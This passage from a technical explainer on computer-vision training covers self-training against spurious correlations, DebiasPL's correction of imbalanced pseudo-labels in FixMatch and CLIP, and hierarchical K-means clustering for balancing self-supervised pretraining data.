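| Task | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Two classes of coloured digits | 94% | 96% |
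| Ten classes, colour matches 95% of labelled images | 82% | 91% |
| Ten classes, colour matches 97% of labelled images | 72% | 67% |

In the last case, the stronger correlation made the starting classifier less accurate, and self-training reduced its accuracy further. On CelebA, many of the faces that the network classified correctly only after self-training were of women with blond hair or men with other hair colours, which suggests that the network had come to rely less on hair colour.

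The unlabelled images must also lack the correlation. If the background in the numerical example agrees with the bird 95% of the time, using the background lowers the loss from 0.050 to 0.024, so self-training would keep the shortcut. Self-labelling methods such as SeLa and DeepCluster meet neither condition on a biased collection, because they start from random weights and train on images that contain the correlation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect them to remove a bias.

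### When pseudo-labels favour some classes

Pseudo-labels can become unbalanced even when every class has a similar number of images. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in FixMatch, which predicts a label for a lightly altered image. If the prediction is confident enough, FixMatch trains the network to give a heavily altered version of the image the same label. On CIFAR-10, with four labelled images per class and the unlabelled images evenly divided among the classes, FixMatch assigned some classes far more images than others throughout training. CLIP also produced unbalanced labels on ImageNet, assigning more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number.

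The researchers attribute much of the imbalance to similar classes. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, for example, and training on those labels made the error harder to correct. Their method, DebiasPL, lowers the score $f_k$ of each class in proportion to how often the network has recently predicted it:

$$\tilde f_k = f_k - \lambda \log \hat p_k$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is a running average of the probability the network gives class $k$, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. If the averages are 0.16 for planes and 0.04 for ships, the correction doubles the odds of "ship" relative to "plane". An image with probabilities of 60% for plane and 40% for ship would then get the label "ship". DINO's centring makes almost the same adjustment to keep its clusters similar in size.

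This correction raised FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.1% to 93.3%. Adding a loss that requires a larger margin for rarely predicted classes raised it to 94.6%. On ImageNet, CLIP scored 59.6% without further training. Training on its pseudo-labels lowered this to 55.7% with ordinary FixMatch and raised it to 68.3% with DebiasPL. DebiasPL also improved FixMatch's accuracy from 67.3% to 79.2% on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest.

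DebiasPL corrects an imbalance between classes, which is different from a shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water and 45 landbirds on land. A network that labels every image by its background predicts 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds. The average prediction is the same for both classes, so the correction changes nothing, although all ten birds on the other class's usual background are mislabelled.

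### Balancing pretraining data with clusters

Clustering can also even out a dataset before training begins. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, use it to select pretraining images from large web collections, in which some subjects are far more common than others. Sampling equally from K-means clusters does not fully solve this, because K-means places more cluster centres where there are more images. With very many clusters, the density of the centres is approximately proportional to

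$$p^{\,d/(d+2)}$$

where $p$ is the density of the images and $d$ is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a region with 100 times the density of images has ten times the density of centres. Running K-means again on the centres reduces the ratio to about three, and a third round reduces it to less than two. Each round has a smaller effect in higher dimensions, so the method builds several levels of clusters. It then divides the desired number of images as evenly as possible among the top-level clusters, and does the same within each one down to the lowest level.

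DINOv3 used this method to select its Instagram training images. It clustered DINOv2 representations at five levels, from 200 million clusters at the lowest to 25,000 at the highest. The full training mixture improved accuracy on ObjectNet, but it also included images selected in other ways, so clustering may not explain the whole gain.

Balancing the clusters weakens a spurious correlation only if the clusters separate the relevant groups. Suppose a collection has 950 photographs of cows on grass and 50 on beaches. If each group has its own cluster, taking 50 images from each makes the backgrounds equally common. If all the cows share one cluster, about 95% of a random sample from it will still show grass. Even perfect separation might not be enough, since balancing the true groups reliably helped SimSiam on only two of the five datasets Hamidieh and colleagues tested.
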